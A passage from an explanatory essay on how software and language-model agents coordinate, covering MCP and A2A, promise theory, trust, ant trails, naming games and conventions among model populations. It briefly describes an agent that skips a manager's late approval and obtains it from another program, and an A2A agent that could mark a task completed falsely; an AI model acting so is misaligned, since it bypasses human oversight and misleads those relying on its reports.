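The protocols that language-model agents use today guarantee much less. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools, data and services (Jones, *MCP Is Growing Up*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 and donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

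The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification dates from 28 July 2026. It defines requests that an application can use to list a server's tools, data resources and prompt templates, and to call a tool. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the project has removed sessions and the opening exchange between the two sides. Each request now carries the protocol version and the capabilities of the application that sends it. Support for long-running tasks has become an optional extension, as the project announced with the release candidate. In Jennings's terms, an MCP tool is usually an object rather than an agent.

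The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is for communication between agents. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates its announcement to April 2025 and its donation to the Linux Foundation to June of that year. Version 1.0 standardises four things, according to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation:

- An Agent Card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate.
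- A Task is a unit of work with an identifier, a history and a current state.
- A Message consists of text, raw data, web links or structured data.
- An Artifact is whatever the task produces.

The designers assumed that each agent is opaque to the others, so an agent that hands out work can follow the task's state but can't inspect the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for tasks lists states including submitted, working, input required, completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Standard operations let an agent send a message, look up a task or ask to cancel it.

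Suppose the depot's agent uses A2A to ask a rival firm's agent to deliver a wardrobe by six. The rival's agent can reject the task, so it passes Jennings's test of being able to refuse. If it accepts, it can report that it is working, then mark the task completed and return a delivery note as the artifact. But the rival's agent sets those states itself, so it could mark the task completed while the wardrobe is still in the van, and the message would still have a valid format. Similarly, Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* reference requires every Agent Card to contain a readable description of the agent, but this doesn't ensure that the description is true.

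The two newer protocols differ from FIPA's standard in what they define and what they leave to the agents.

| | FIPA (2002) | MCP (July 2026) | A2A (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who communicates | Agents | An AI application and a server that offers tools or data | Agents, often from different firms |
| What a message type identifies | The sender's purpose, such as informing or proposing | An operation, such as listing or calling tools | An operation, such as sending a message or cancelling a task |
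| What the rules define | The beliefs and intentions behind each message | The form of requests and replies | The form of messages and the states of a task |
| Sincerity | Assumed | Left open | Left open |
| Agents' goals | Left open | Left open | Left open |

A2A does not distinguish between informing and proposing, as FIPA does. If an agent writes "I can deliver the wardrobe for 12", the receiving model has to work out from the text whether this is an estimate or a binding offer. Language models can often do that, and developers don't have to use the formal languages that FIPA's definitions rely on. But two agents may read the same sentence differently, and the protocol has no rule for deciding which is right.

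A2A is closer to Singh's proposal than FIPA's standard is in one respect, because both sides can see the state of a task but neither can see the other's beliefs. Dignum and Dignum complained in 2025 that current agents have no explicit commitments for an outsider to inspect. A2A does not define what an agent owes once it has accepted a task, so this complaint applies even to agents that follow the protocol exactly.

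Developers can add such rules on top. The three firms could send their bids for the loading slot as structured data in A2A messages, and the depot's agent could apply the second-price rule to them. The firms would still have to agree on that rule separately and trust the depot to apply it. If firm A won the slot and then refused to pay, A2A could at most show a payment task marked as rejected.

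## How can agents cooperate if none can command another?

A protocol can show that firm A has refused to pay for its loading slot, but it can't make the firm pay. Promise theory assumes that agents in any group cannot command one another, and it works out which declarations they must exchange to cooperate. Mark Burgess proposed the theory in 2004 in connection with CFEngine, a program from 1993 for managing computers in data centres.

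### From commands to a desired state

An administrator of thousands of computers can send commands to each one, but usually doesn't know each machine's exact state. If the command is to add a line to a settings file, a computer that is switched off misses the command, and one that receives it twice ends up with the line twice.

CFEngine places an agent on each computer and gives it a description of the state the computer should be in. The agent compares this with the actual state and makes repairs. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, describes the repair as a mapping with a fixed point. If f is the repair, q the computer's current state and q* the promised one, then

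f(q) = q* and f(q*) = q*

The repair brings the computer to the promised state from any starting state, and repeating it does no harm. In the example, the agent would add the line only if the file lacked it, so the administrator doesn't have to know which computers already have the line.

This shows that machines can maintain themselves without remote commands, but not that they have goals of their own, since an authorised operator writes the policy. If one operator writes it for every machine, the data centre is centrally designed but not centrally controlled, like the contract net.

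Agents in the contract net were not centrally controlled, and neither were the rational agents that Rosenschein and Genesereth studied in 1985. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) nevertheless describes the agents in computer science's multi-agent systems as centrally controlled machines, and presents promise theory as a break with that field. Promise theory differs from the earlier work mainly in treating every component as autonomous, however simple, and in requiring the modeller to write down the receiver's acceptance as a separate step.

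### An agent can promise only its own behaviour

The theory rests on one rule, that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. A shop can promise to hand a wardrobe to a courier and to rely on the courier's help, but it can't promise that the courier will deliver the wardrobe.

In this theory, an agent is any bounded thing whose behaviour no outside influence can fully determine. It doesn't need to think or have free will. Burgess's examples include cells, people, programs and door handles. A promise is an intention that an agent makes known to others. It doesn't guarantee the outcome, and the agent may not intend to keep it.

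This is a much weaker notion of autonomy than Luck and d'Inverno's, since a door handle has no motivations. It is also unclear who makes the door handle's promise. In *A static Theory of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2008) imagine an intelligent agent that promises on the object's behalf, which is hard to reconcile with the rule. In *Quantitative Promise Theory*, Burgess instead defines intent as a persistent bias in behaviour that shows up as a stable probability distribution. By this definition, both a door handle and a river that floods every spring can have intent.

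### Offers, acceptances and impositions

Burgess draws a promise as an arrow from one agent to another and labels it with what the agent promises. The main forms, with S as the sender and R as the receiver, are these:

- **Offer,** S → R: +b. S will provide b to R.
- **Acceptance,** R → S: −b. R will take b from S.
- **Conditional promise,** S → R: +b|c. S will provide b if c holds.

An offer alone has no effect on the receiver. Both sides have to keep their promises, and only the part on which they overlap passes between them. Suppose a server offers a client daily and weekly backups, and the client accepts only weekly ones. The overlap is

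{daily, weekly} ∩ {weekly} = {weekly}

so only the weekly backups take place. If the client accepted only monthly backups, the overlap would be empty and there would be no backups at all, even though the server was ready to make them.

Onlookers who know only half of such an arrangement can misjudge it. Bergstra and Burgess (2019), in *Promise Theory*, note that an agent who knows only of the offer will expect all of it, while one who knows both promises will expect only the overlap between them. For example, an auditor who had seen only the server's offer might report a missing backup every Tuesday, although neither side had broken a promise.

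A conditional promise is incomplete until the agent also promises to obtain whatever the condition requires. If a courier promises to deliver a wardrobe once the shop hands it over, the customer also needs to know that the courier will accept it from the shop. Conditions can also block each other. If firm A promises to pay once it has the loading slot, and the depot promises the slot once firm A has paid, nothing happens until one of them risks going first, even though both are willing.

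An imposition is an attempt to get another agent to do something it hasn't agreed to. It can be anything from a hint to a command. Burgess compares it to throwing a ball, without arranging it first, to someone who may be looking away or may not want to catch it. An imposition can still succeed if the receiver has promised in advance to accept that kind of request. A shopkeeper doesn't know who will ask for milk today, but has already announced that the shop sells it. In these terms, what Jennings calls an object has accepted in advance every call to its public methods.

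### A delivery in eight promises

A shop sells a wardrobe to a customer and uses a courier to deliver it. Let E be the result that the customer has the wardrobe, and P the courier's delivery service. Burgess writes E(P) for a promise of E that depends on P, together with a promise to use P. The complete arrangement consists of eight promises.

| From | To | Promise | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Customer | +E(P) | You will have the wardrobe if a courier helps me, and I am using one |
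| Customer | Shop | −E(P) | I accept the wardrobe on those terms |
| Shop | Courier | +E | I will hand over the wardrobe |
| Courier | Shop | −E | I will take it from you |
| Courier | Shop | +P | I will deliver it to the customer |
| Shop | Courier | −P | I will use your delivery service |
| Courier | Customer | +P(E) | I will bring the wardrobe if the shop gives it to me, and I am accepting it from the shop |
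| Customer | Courier | −P(E) | I will receive it from you |

In everyday life, most of these promises are implicit in contracts and habits. Writing them out shows where the delivery could fail. The wardrobe could sit in the shop, even though the shop was ready to hand it over, if the courier hadn't promised to take it. Without the customer's promise to the courier, the van may arrive at a locked door.

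Alternatively, each party can pass the wardrobe to the next without checking what happens to it, which *Promise Theory* calls "fire and forget". This takes fewer promises, but the shop never learns whether the wardrobe arrived. If the chain breaks, somebody has to notice and restart it.

If the wardrobe passes through N couriers, *Promise Theory* gives the number of promises as 4N(N + 1), which is 8 for one courier and 48 for three. But the book's own list for three couriers contains 20 promises, made up of ten offers and ten acceptances. Extending the list's pattern gives 6N + 2 promises, so the number grows linearly with N rather than quadratically.

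Growth with N² does occur if the parties trust one another as little as possible. In the shorter list, the shop learns about the second courier's promise only from the first, who could distort it. To avoid relying on such reports, every agent has to tell every other agent directly what it will do. With the shop and the customer, there are N + 2 agents, and the number of pairs among them is

(N + 2)(N + 1) / 2

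With ten couriers, there are 66 pairs of parties, so 132 declarations are needed if each party makes just one to each of the others. With twenty couriers, 462 are needed. Doubling the number of couriers therefore multiplies the declarations by 3.5, whereas the shorter list would roughly double, from 62 promises to 122. Burgess accepts that people often choose to trust the chain because checking all of it would take too much work.

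### Rebuilding a hierarchy from promises

In promise theory, no agent can command another, but agents can promise to follow a dispatcher. *Promise Theory* breaks a promise to follow into three parts: the leader tells the follower what it intends to do, the follower promises to take in that information, and the follower promises to do the same. If the leader changes its plan, the follower changes with it. If the follower also makes a different promise of its own on the same matter, the promises conflict.

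Authority to give orders requires a mandate. Suppose the depot's couriers choose a dispatcher and promise them a mandate to set the loading order, which the dispatcher accepts. The dispatcher then promises to make decisions as long as the mandate lasts, and the couriers promise to accept those decisions. The couriers can withdraw their promises, even though the arrangement may look like central control from the outside.

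Following a leader can save agents a lot of work. Twelve couriers would have 66 relationships to manage if they had to agree on a loading order pair by pair, but only twelve if they followed a dispatcher. Burgess also counts a rule, a compass direction or a trail as a leader if agents align their behaviour with it. The theory therefore doesn't favour decentralised systems, and *Promise Theory* explicitly warns against reading it as a case for decentralisation or self-reliance.

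Calling obedience voluntary is less convincing when the follower has no real way to stop. A warehouse robot wired to carry out every command from the control room can be modelled as having promised to accept them, but it can't withdraw the promise. *Promise Theory* partly deals with such cases by redrawing the boundary between agents. If a stronger agent completely absorbs a weaker one, outsiders can treat the two as a single larger agent, which can make promises about all its parts. This keeps the rule intact, but the model no longer shows that one part is coercing another. The book acknowledges that overwhelming force would require giving up the idea of autonomous intention.

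### Trust as a rate of checking

Since promises can fail, a receiver has to decide how closely to watch the sender. Burgess divides trust into two parts. The first is an estimate of the sender's trustworthiness, based on its record and perhaps its reputation, which the receiver uses to decide whether to deal with the sender. The second is how often the receiver checks that the sender is keeping its promises. For example, the less a customer trusts a courier, the more often they check the tracking page.

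Burgess gives a formula for the rate of checking, v:

v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk) / ρ)

V_S is the receiver's estimate of how well the sender will keep its promise. The receiver compares this with V_R, its assessment of its own effort in accepting that promise. The gap between them is the shortfall in trust. "Risk" is the part of the shortfall that the receiver decides to tolerate. ρ measures how heavily the receiver is involved.

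Suppose ρ is 2 and the shortfall is 9. A receiver who tolerates no risk checks three times an hour, while one who tolerates a risk of 5 does so twice. The receiver doesn't need to check if the sender's estimated trustworthiness meets or exceeds the standard.

The formula comes from an analogy with physics in which Burgess treats trustworthiness as potential energy and checking as kinetic energy. The effort of checking, ½ρv², therefore grows with the square of its rate. In the example, the effort falls from 9 to 4 when the rate falls from three checks to two. Burgess supports the square with dimensional analysis and earlier theoretical work, but the paper presents no measurements of this effort. The square seems wrong for many software systems. If a program looks up a delivery's status ten times instead of once, it usually makes ten times as many requests, not a hundred times as many.

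The qualitative idea doesn't depend on the square. Distrust takes effort, so an agent with limited resources has to choose between checking and accepting risk. Burgess points out that this choice differs between machines. A battery-powered vehicle has to ration its checks, while a program in a data centre with plenty of power could watch its partners almost constantly.

### Promises compared with obligations

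The couriers could also coordinate through obligations, with penalties for those who don't comply. Bergstra and Burgess argue that promises reduce uncertainty more than obligations do, mainly because a promise comes from the agent whose behaviour it concerns, while obligations can come from many sources that don't know about one another.

Suppose the depot's manager orders a courier to be at the loading bay at nine, and a customer's contract requires the same courier to be at the customer's door at nine. Neither the manager nor the customer can see the conflict. The courier can see it but can't resolve it without talking to both. A courier who instead decides what to promise has all the relevant information, and can promise nine o'clock to one and ten o'clock to the other.

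Bergstra and Burgess add that someone who imposes an obligation cannot know whether the other agent has committed to it. A promise at least reveals an apparent intention, which others can compare with what happens and so adjust their trust in the agent. They also reject the view that a promise is just an obligation to keep it. For example, promising a neighbour that the cat has already been fed creates no duty to do anything in future.

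They also list points in favour of obligations: laws and regulations give obligations a formal status, and logicians have studied them for decades. They accept that some promises create obligations, such as a witness's promise in court to tell the truth. They admit that their comparison is somewhat asymmetric, because it isn't based on a proper definition of obligation.

Their argument shows that the courier is well placed to avoid conflicting promises, but not that the courier will avoid them. The courier can promise nine o'clock to both parties, by mistake or to win business, without either knowing. By Bergstra and Burgess's own account, a promise is worth nothing without trust, and trust may depend on a record of promises kept, which a new courier lacks. If a court or a deposit makes breaking a contract expensive, the resulting obligation could reduce a customer's uncertainty more than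 the courier's promise would. Where agents meet often and no one can enforce penalties, the advantage shifts towards promises.

Singh's theory of commitments is a closer rival, because it also starts from independent agents and their declarations. Bergstra and Burgess distinguish promises from commitments, but the difference is partly a matter of vocabulary. They define a commitment as a private decision in favour of an intention, whereas Singh's commitments are public and arise from messages, so they resemble what Bergstra and Burgess call promises.

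A more important difference appears when two parties disagree. For example, a courier might promise to deliver a wardrobe by six, reach the customer's building at 5:55, and get it through the door at 6:05. Under Singh's approach, the agreed record settles the dispute if the parties also defined "delivered" beforehand. In promise theory, each agent makes its own assessment, so the courier may consider the promise kept even if the customer doesn't. Bergstra and Burgess call a promise kept "in absolute terms" only if all the agents who know of it assess it as kept.

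Promise theory describes this disagreement accurately but doesn't settle whether the courier should be paid. Singh's approach is more useful for rival firms that exchange money, provided they can agree on a record. Promise theory can still describe agents that share no record, and the firms could use it to list the promises needed to create one.

### Is the receiver responsible?

Because a receiver can refuse what it is promised, Burgess argues that it has the final say over the outcome (the "downstream principle"). Burgess infers that when a supplier lets a receiver down, only the receiver's own policy is at fault, because the receiver could have planned for failure and used more than one supplier.

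This is sound engineering advice. A hospital that needs electricity shouldn't depend on one cable, however reliable the power company is. The principle also corrects the habit of looking for causes only at the source. In an example from *Promise Theory*, a doctor promises that some pills will cure a patient, but can't bring about the cure because the patient doesn't take them.

But an agent that can prevent an outcome may still be unable to bring it about. A patient can prevent a cure by not taking the pills, but taking them won't help if they don't work. Similarly, residents of a village served by only one courier firm can refuse a delivery, but if the firm stops coming, they have no other firm to call.

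*Promise Theory* weakens the principle for agents that have no alternative. It ties an agent's causal responsibility to its freedom to obtain the promised outcome elsewhere, and it allows that an agent constrained by other considerations may not be negligent. By that definition, the villagers bear little or no causal responsibility for the missing parcels. Burgess describes agents in this position as having effectively promised away their independence. That description fits a firm that chose to close its own delivery department, but not people who never had a second supplier.

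A receiver with two suppliers may still be vulnerable. Two couriers, for example, may depend on the same ferry. The theory assumes that outsiders can't see how an agent works inside, so the customer can't tell whether the second courier is a real backup unless the couriers disclose their arrangements.

Burgess treats moral responsibility as a human judgement that the theory doesn't formalise, so the downstream principle is best read as advice to receivers to protect themselves where they can. It is not a reason to excuse a supplier who breaks a promise, and excusing suppliers would remove one of their incentives to be careful.

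### Promises and probabilities

Customers can't learn from a list of promises how likely a delivery is, so in *Quantitative Promise Theory*, Burgess adds probabilities and keeps them separate from the promises. The notations look alike, but b|c in promise theory means that an agent intends to do b if c holds, while P(b|c) in probability theory is the probability of b given c. If a courier promises to deliver every parcel that customers have paid for, and 90 out of 100 such parcels arrive, the estimated probability of delivery is 0.9. This estimate isn't part of the promise, which would stay the same if the estimate fell to 0.5.

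Agents can estimate such numbers with very little memory. Burgess describes a running average that gives less weight to older events:

new average = λ × old average + (1 − λ) × latest value

λ is a number below 1 that determines how slowly the agent forgets. Suppose a customer uses this formula to track a courier's reliability, counting a delivery as 1 and a failure as 0, with λ at 0.8. If the average is 0.9, a failed delivery lowers the average to 0.72. A second failure lowers it to 0.58, and a delivery after that raises it to 0.66. The customer has to store only this average, and could use it as the estimate of trustworthiness that determines how often to check.

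The paper also gives limits for how long a chain of agents takes to keep a joint promise. It takes at least as long as the slowest agent and at most the sum of all the agents' times. If three couriers need two, three and four hours, the whole delivery takes between four and nine hours, plus the time the observer needs to register the result. The couriers take the full nine hours if each has to wait for the previous one.

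### What does the theory predict?

The four-to-nine-hour range is correct, but anyone planning the deliveries could work it out without mentioning promises. *Promise Theory* gives a more detailed example, comparing three ways for a client to get an answer from a pool of servers. In the first, a dispatcher passes on both the request and the reply. In the second, it passes on only the request, and the server replies directly. In the third, the client picks a server itself. If a server needs 1 second and the dispatcher 0.2 seconds for each message, the delays are 1.4, 1.2 and 1 second. The dispatcher is also a single point of failure in the first two designs. An engineer could reach these results too without promises, by adding up the times on an ordinary diagram. Promise theory contributes a checklist that makes it harder to overlook a step, such as the servers' promise to report how long their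 queues are.

The more distinctive claim, that influence requires acceptance, is difficult to test because a modeller can always add an acceptance afterwards. *Promise Theory* explains that one billiard ball can move another only because both are elastic, and treats this elasticity as a prior promise. A modeller can similarly conclude that the receiver accepted a command if it succeeds and did not accept it if it fails, so the claim, used this way, is compatible with any result.

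Burgess holds that impositions, or requests an agent hasn't agreed to accept, are generally ineffective. Researchers could test this by asking a group of agents to declare in advance which requests they will accept, then sending them both declared and undeclared requests and comparing how many of each succeed. The undeclared requests should fail more often if Burgess is right, whereas a theory of obedient agents would predict little difference. In the 2026 review of the theory, Burgess supports the claim with reasoning and examples but doesn't report such an experiment.

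Burgess also argues from the sampling theorem that a system of autonomous agents can never be fully predictable from outside. To capture a signal completely, an observer has to sample it at more than twice its highest frequency. The agents in a group can't all sample one another this fast, because each would have to be faster than all the others. The theorem limits how well agents can follow continuous changes, such as another vehicle's movements. The argument is weaker for messages, because a slow agent can queue them and read them later, as long as they don't keep arriving faster than it can read them.

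A language model's response to a prompt is not precisely predictable, so although a prompt looks like a command, Burgess compares it to a loose acceptance of whatever the model is already configured to offer. Longer prompts can remove ambiguities, but they can also introduce contradictions. Two agents that run on the same model may still misunderstand each other, because each interprets a message in its own context. If one of the depot's agents has been reading customer contracts and another the staff rota, the first may take "finished by six" to mean delivered by six, while the second takes it to mean back at the depot by six.

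Burgess also describes how human oversight could fail. An agent waiting for a person's approval may judge that the person has broken a promise to reply in time, and take its next step without them. At the depot, an agent might ask the manager to approve an expensive detour, wait ten minutes and then get approval from another program.

Promise theory shows that this could happen but can't predict how often. That depends on how the agent assesses a late reply, and Burgess calls the need to know each agent's own assessment function "a major obstacle to modelling". An observer's assessment can't replace the agent's, because the agent acts on its own assessment. The depot could estimate its own agent's function by running the agent a thousand times with replies that arrive after one minute, ten minutes or an hour, but it would need a rival firm's cooperation to do the same for that firm's agent.

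## Can agents coordinate without a controller or a prior agreement?

Agents in promise theory declare what they will do before others rely on them. But birds in a flock coordinate without declaring anything, and two couriers who have never met can usually carry a piano together. These groups have no controller or prior agreement, so something else must explain their coordination.

### Flocks and ant trails

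An animator who wants a flock on screen can script the path of every bird. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, tried a simulation instead, in which each bird steers by what is happening around it. According to SIGGRAPH's *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, a summary from the computer graphics organisation, each bird follows three rules, and an earlier rule takes precedence over a later one:

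1. Avoid collisions with neighbours and obstacles.
2. Match the speed and direction of neighbours.
3. Stay close to neighbours.

The second rule prevents many of the collisions that the first is meant to prevent, because a bird that flies at the same speed and in the same direction as its neighbours is unlikely to hit them. Under the third rule, a bird heads for the centre of the birds near it, not the centre of the whole flock, so a flock can split around a pylon and close up again behind it.

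Unlike Reynolds's simulated birds, ants have no programmer. They coordinate partly by laying trails of pheromone while foraging, a scent that attracts other ants, which then reinforce the trail. *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) gives the classic example.

Suppose two paths lead from a nest to food. One takes a minute each way and the other takes two. Two ants set out together, one on each path, and mark the ground in both directions. After two minutes, the first ant is back and has marked its path twice. The second has just reached the food and has marked its path once. A third ant leaving the nest is now more likely to take the shorter path, even though no ant has compared the two, and its own marks widen the difference.

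Factors other than timing can also lead a colony to prefer the shorter path. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) compared mathematical models with laboratory experiments on another species, *Lasius niger*, and found that marking in both directions contributed much less than U-turns made along the way. The angle of a fork can matter too. In an experimental study that Theraulaz co-authored, two-thirds of the Argentine ants at an uneven fork took the branch that deviated less from their direction of travel. An observer who sees only that a colony prefers the shorter path can't tell which of these behaviours is responsible.

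The feedback can also preserve a bad choice. If a shorter path opens after the ants have heavily marked a longer one, most newcomers may keep following the old trail.

### The naming game, round by round

Many problems have several equally good solutions, and agents only need to pick the same one. Couriers can use any name for a loading bay, for example, as long as they all use the same name. Such a shared solution is called a convention.

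The naming game, which goes back to work by Luc Steels in 1995, models how a convention can arise from meetings between two agents at a time. Each agent keeps a list of names, which starts empty. In each round, chance selects a speaker and a listener. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener doesn't know the name, it adds it to its own list. If it does, both agents delete every other name. One possible game among three couriers goes like this:

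| Round | What happens | X knows | Y knows | Z knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X invents "dock" and says it to Y, who adds it | dock | dock | – |
| 2 | Z invents "ramp" and says it to Y, who adds it | dock | dock, ramp | ramp |
| 3 | Y says "ramp" to X, who adds it | dock, ramp | dock, ramp | ramp |
| 4 | X says "ramp" to Z, who knows it | ramp | dock, ramp | ramp |
| 5 | Z says "ramp" to Y, who knows it | ramp | ramp | ramp |

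Nobody counted votes or saw the whole group. If X had said "dock" in round 4, Z would have added it, and the group could still have settled on either name.

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages that larger groups go through. Agents first collect many names, then their lists slowly overlap more, and finally one name quickly takes over. When all N agents can meet one another, the number of interactions needed to agree grows roughly as N^(3/2). A group four times as large therefore needs about eight times as many interactions, or twice as many per agent.

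The game depends on agents detecting when they agree. De Nobili and colleagues used a language model to determine whether the listener accepted each name. At the least random setting, Phi-3 accepted names already on the listener's list only about 75% of the time. A group of 150 such agents still had about seven names in use after 90,000 interactions and had not reached consensus when the run ended at 175,000.

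### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a similar game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a population. The agents therefore had a reason to match their current partner but none to seek agreement across the whole group.

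All four models reached consensus anyway. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 population rounds, with each agent playing once or twice per round on average. Llama 2, the least advanced of the four, took longer. Populations of 200 agents reached consensus in a similar number of rounds.

The researchers gave every agent the same model and prompt, which makes this a case of central design, but they didn't choose the winning letter. The agents' individual preferences don't fully explain the result either. When the choice was between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, yet populations of Llama 3.1 agents favoured M.

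The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed experiences. An agent that had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent with the same history chose Q 45% of the time, when it would have been 85% if the model treated the letters alike. Across the likely histories, agents chose M in 56% of third interactions. M then appeared in more of the successful matches, and the small imbalance grew because agents almost always repeat a letter that has just succeeded.

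Interaction can even reverse agents' individual preferences. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, calculated how likely each model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, and used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. For one pair of words, Llama agents that individually preferred one word tended to settle on the other in groups of six or more. Chance mattered less as groups grew, and above a certain size, every run that reached consensus ended on the same word.

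### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suspected that the models were reproducing descriptions of such experiments in their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, but fewer predicted how the game would end.

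In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that every model they asked took the prompt to describe a different game, one with two players rather than a population. Sticking to the first success works well for two players, but if everyone in a population did so, different pairs would settle on different letters. A memorised outcome would also not explain why agents who always play another letter can overturn a settled convention.

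The reply is convincing about the group's result but less so about each agent's behaviour. The models may well have learned from text to repeat what worked, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that this is possible. Where the habit came from makes little difference to predicting how a population of models will behave, but it matters more to researchers who want to use such populations as stand-ins for people.

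In an independent test, some groups of agents agreed through a different shortcut, choosing the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the naming game on twelve small models, also with 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. Ten of the twelve formed conventions. Six did so after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect a convention, while the classic naming game took a median of 2,076. In the five of these six with detailed records, the agents always agreed on the first listed name, starting from the first interaction.

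Bin Tareaf then shuffled the list separately for each agent. Those five models still reached consensus, but took 75 to 129 interactions, apparently because copies of one model tend to favour the same name. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so the order of the list can't explain their result. But small changes to a prompt can have large effects. When Bin Tareaf described the agents' persona in a table rather than a sentence, the share of runs in which Phi-3 formed conventions fell from 90% to zero.

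### When the agents run on different models

Copies of one model already have much in common, so Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed three models of different strength from the same family, with eight agents per model. They filled each agent's memory with its own model's label, a meaningless string of letters, and offered no reward for agreeing. In all seven families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the strongest model's label won most often. In a simpler test with 12 agents of a larger Claude model and 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 81% of the time.

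Minegishi and colleagues describe the process with an equation from evolutionary game theory:

dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ_l w_l x_l²)

Here x_k is label k's share of what the agents say, and τ is time in units of how long it takes to renew an agent's memory. The weight w_k measures how strongly the model that started with label k amplifies the majority view in its memory. The sum runs over all the labels.

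The fitted weights for three Gemma 4 models, from the largest model to the smallest, were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. If each label has a third of the total, the expression in brackets is about 0.13 for the largest model's label, 0.05 for the middle one's and −0.18 for the smallest one's, so the largest model's label grows fastest. Its growth speeds up as its share rises. That label won 78% of these trials, but the researchers fitted the weights to the same runs, so this isn't independent confirmation.

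The advantage seems to depend on a large gap in capability. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three similarly sized models from different families, the models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, which is fairly close to even.

### How many agents does it take to change a convention?

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly populations held to a convention. They started with every agent agreeing on one letter, then introduced a committed minority that always played the other. Once this minority reached a critical size, the whole population switched.

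The critical size ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% (16 agents out of 24, which is no longer a minority), depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven of the small models. Two switched at 20% and five only at 30% or more, so no threshold fell within the 21–25% range reported for people.

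Even within one model, the share of agents needed to change a population's convention can depend on the direction of the change. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found a pair of conventions for which 3% of agents could move a DeepSeek population in one direction, but more than 63% were needed to move it in the other.

The threshold also depends on who meets whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. On the most uneven network, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they had the fewest. For most of the models, populations on networks were easier to change than populations in which any agent could meet any other.

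### Teamwork with strangers

Conventions take repeated meetings to form, but a courier sent by an agency for one day has to be useful immediately. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, contrasted this situation with ordinary teamwork, in which people usually practise together and developers give robots common languages and protocols. Such a team may settle its tactics before a match, in what Stone calls a "locker room agreement". In ad hoc teamwork, different developers have programmed the agents, and nobody can plan a team strategy in advance.

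Stone and colleagues challenged AI researchers to build an agent that can cooperate with many types of unfamiliar teammate. The designer controls only that agent, so it has to do most of the adapting. If the agency courier's new colleague always takes the front of the piano, the courier should take the back, even if the courier is used to taking the front.

Agents that have trained only with each other may find it especially hard to coordinate with new partners without a prior agreement, as the card game Hanabi illustrates. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and work together to play cards in the right order for up to 25 points. They can give only a few hints about a card's colour or number, so experienced players add extra meanings to them. "This card is red" may mean "play it now" to one pair and "don't throw it away" to another.

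When two agents practise only with each other, training rewards any meaning they both give to a hint. Suppose there are ten kinds of hint, each with two equally good meanings, and every training run settles on one meaning for each at random. Partners from the same run agree about all ten, while agents from separate runs agree about five on average and about all ten only once in 1,024 cases. An excellent score with its training partner is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will do with a stranger.

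Early attempts to use language models in Hanabi had more basic problems. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports average scores of around 10 for BERT and DistilBERT, two small, older models, although their best game reached 23. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found that the strategies of different language-model agents could diverge significantly even with identical instructions.

People seem to rely on more than the literal content of a hint. Figures in *The Convention Gap* (2026), which analyses 100,545 plays in Hanabi, imply that about 82% of plays were logically certain to succeed in games between AI players, compared with about 50% in games that included a person. An uncertain play may rest on a convention, which a certain play doesn't need, or it may be a gamble.

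Language models can also develop conventions that people don't share. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of language models formed conventions in a communication game, but human-model pairs did not. With a suitable prompt, the model pairs' messages were accurate, used much the same words and were about as short as people's. The paper suggests that models may understand one another because they share biases from their architecture, training data and prompt.

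Without a protocol, agents need something else in common. Ants share an environment that holds a mark until the next ant arrives. Players of the naming game need to keep meeting and to remember what worked. Strangers who meet only once have to be similar enough to interpret a hint the same way. Two delivery robots from rival firms may have none of these when they first meet at the loading bay, so their firms would do better to agree on a queue rule beforehand.

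## What can be predicted when one designer writes every agent?

If one firm owns both delivery robots, it can write both programs and doesn't have to agree on a queue rule with anyone. But Durfee and Rosenschein point out that agents built to help one another can still flood each other with useless information or distract each other with unimportant tasks. How much of this behavior the firm can predict depends largely on what each robot can see and how much freedom its program allows.

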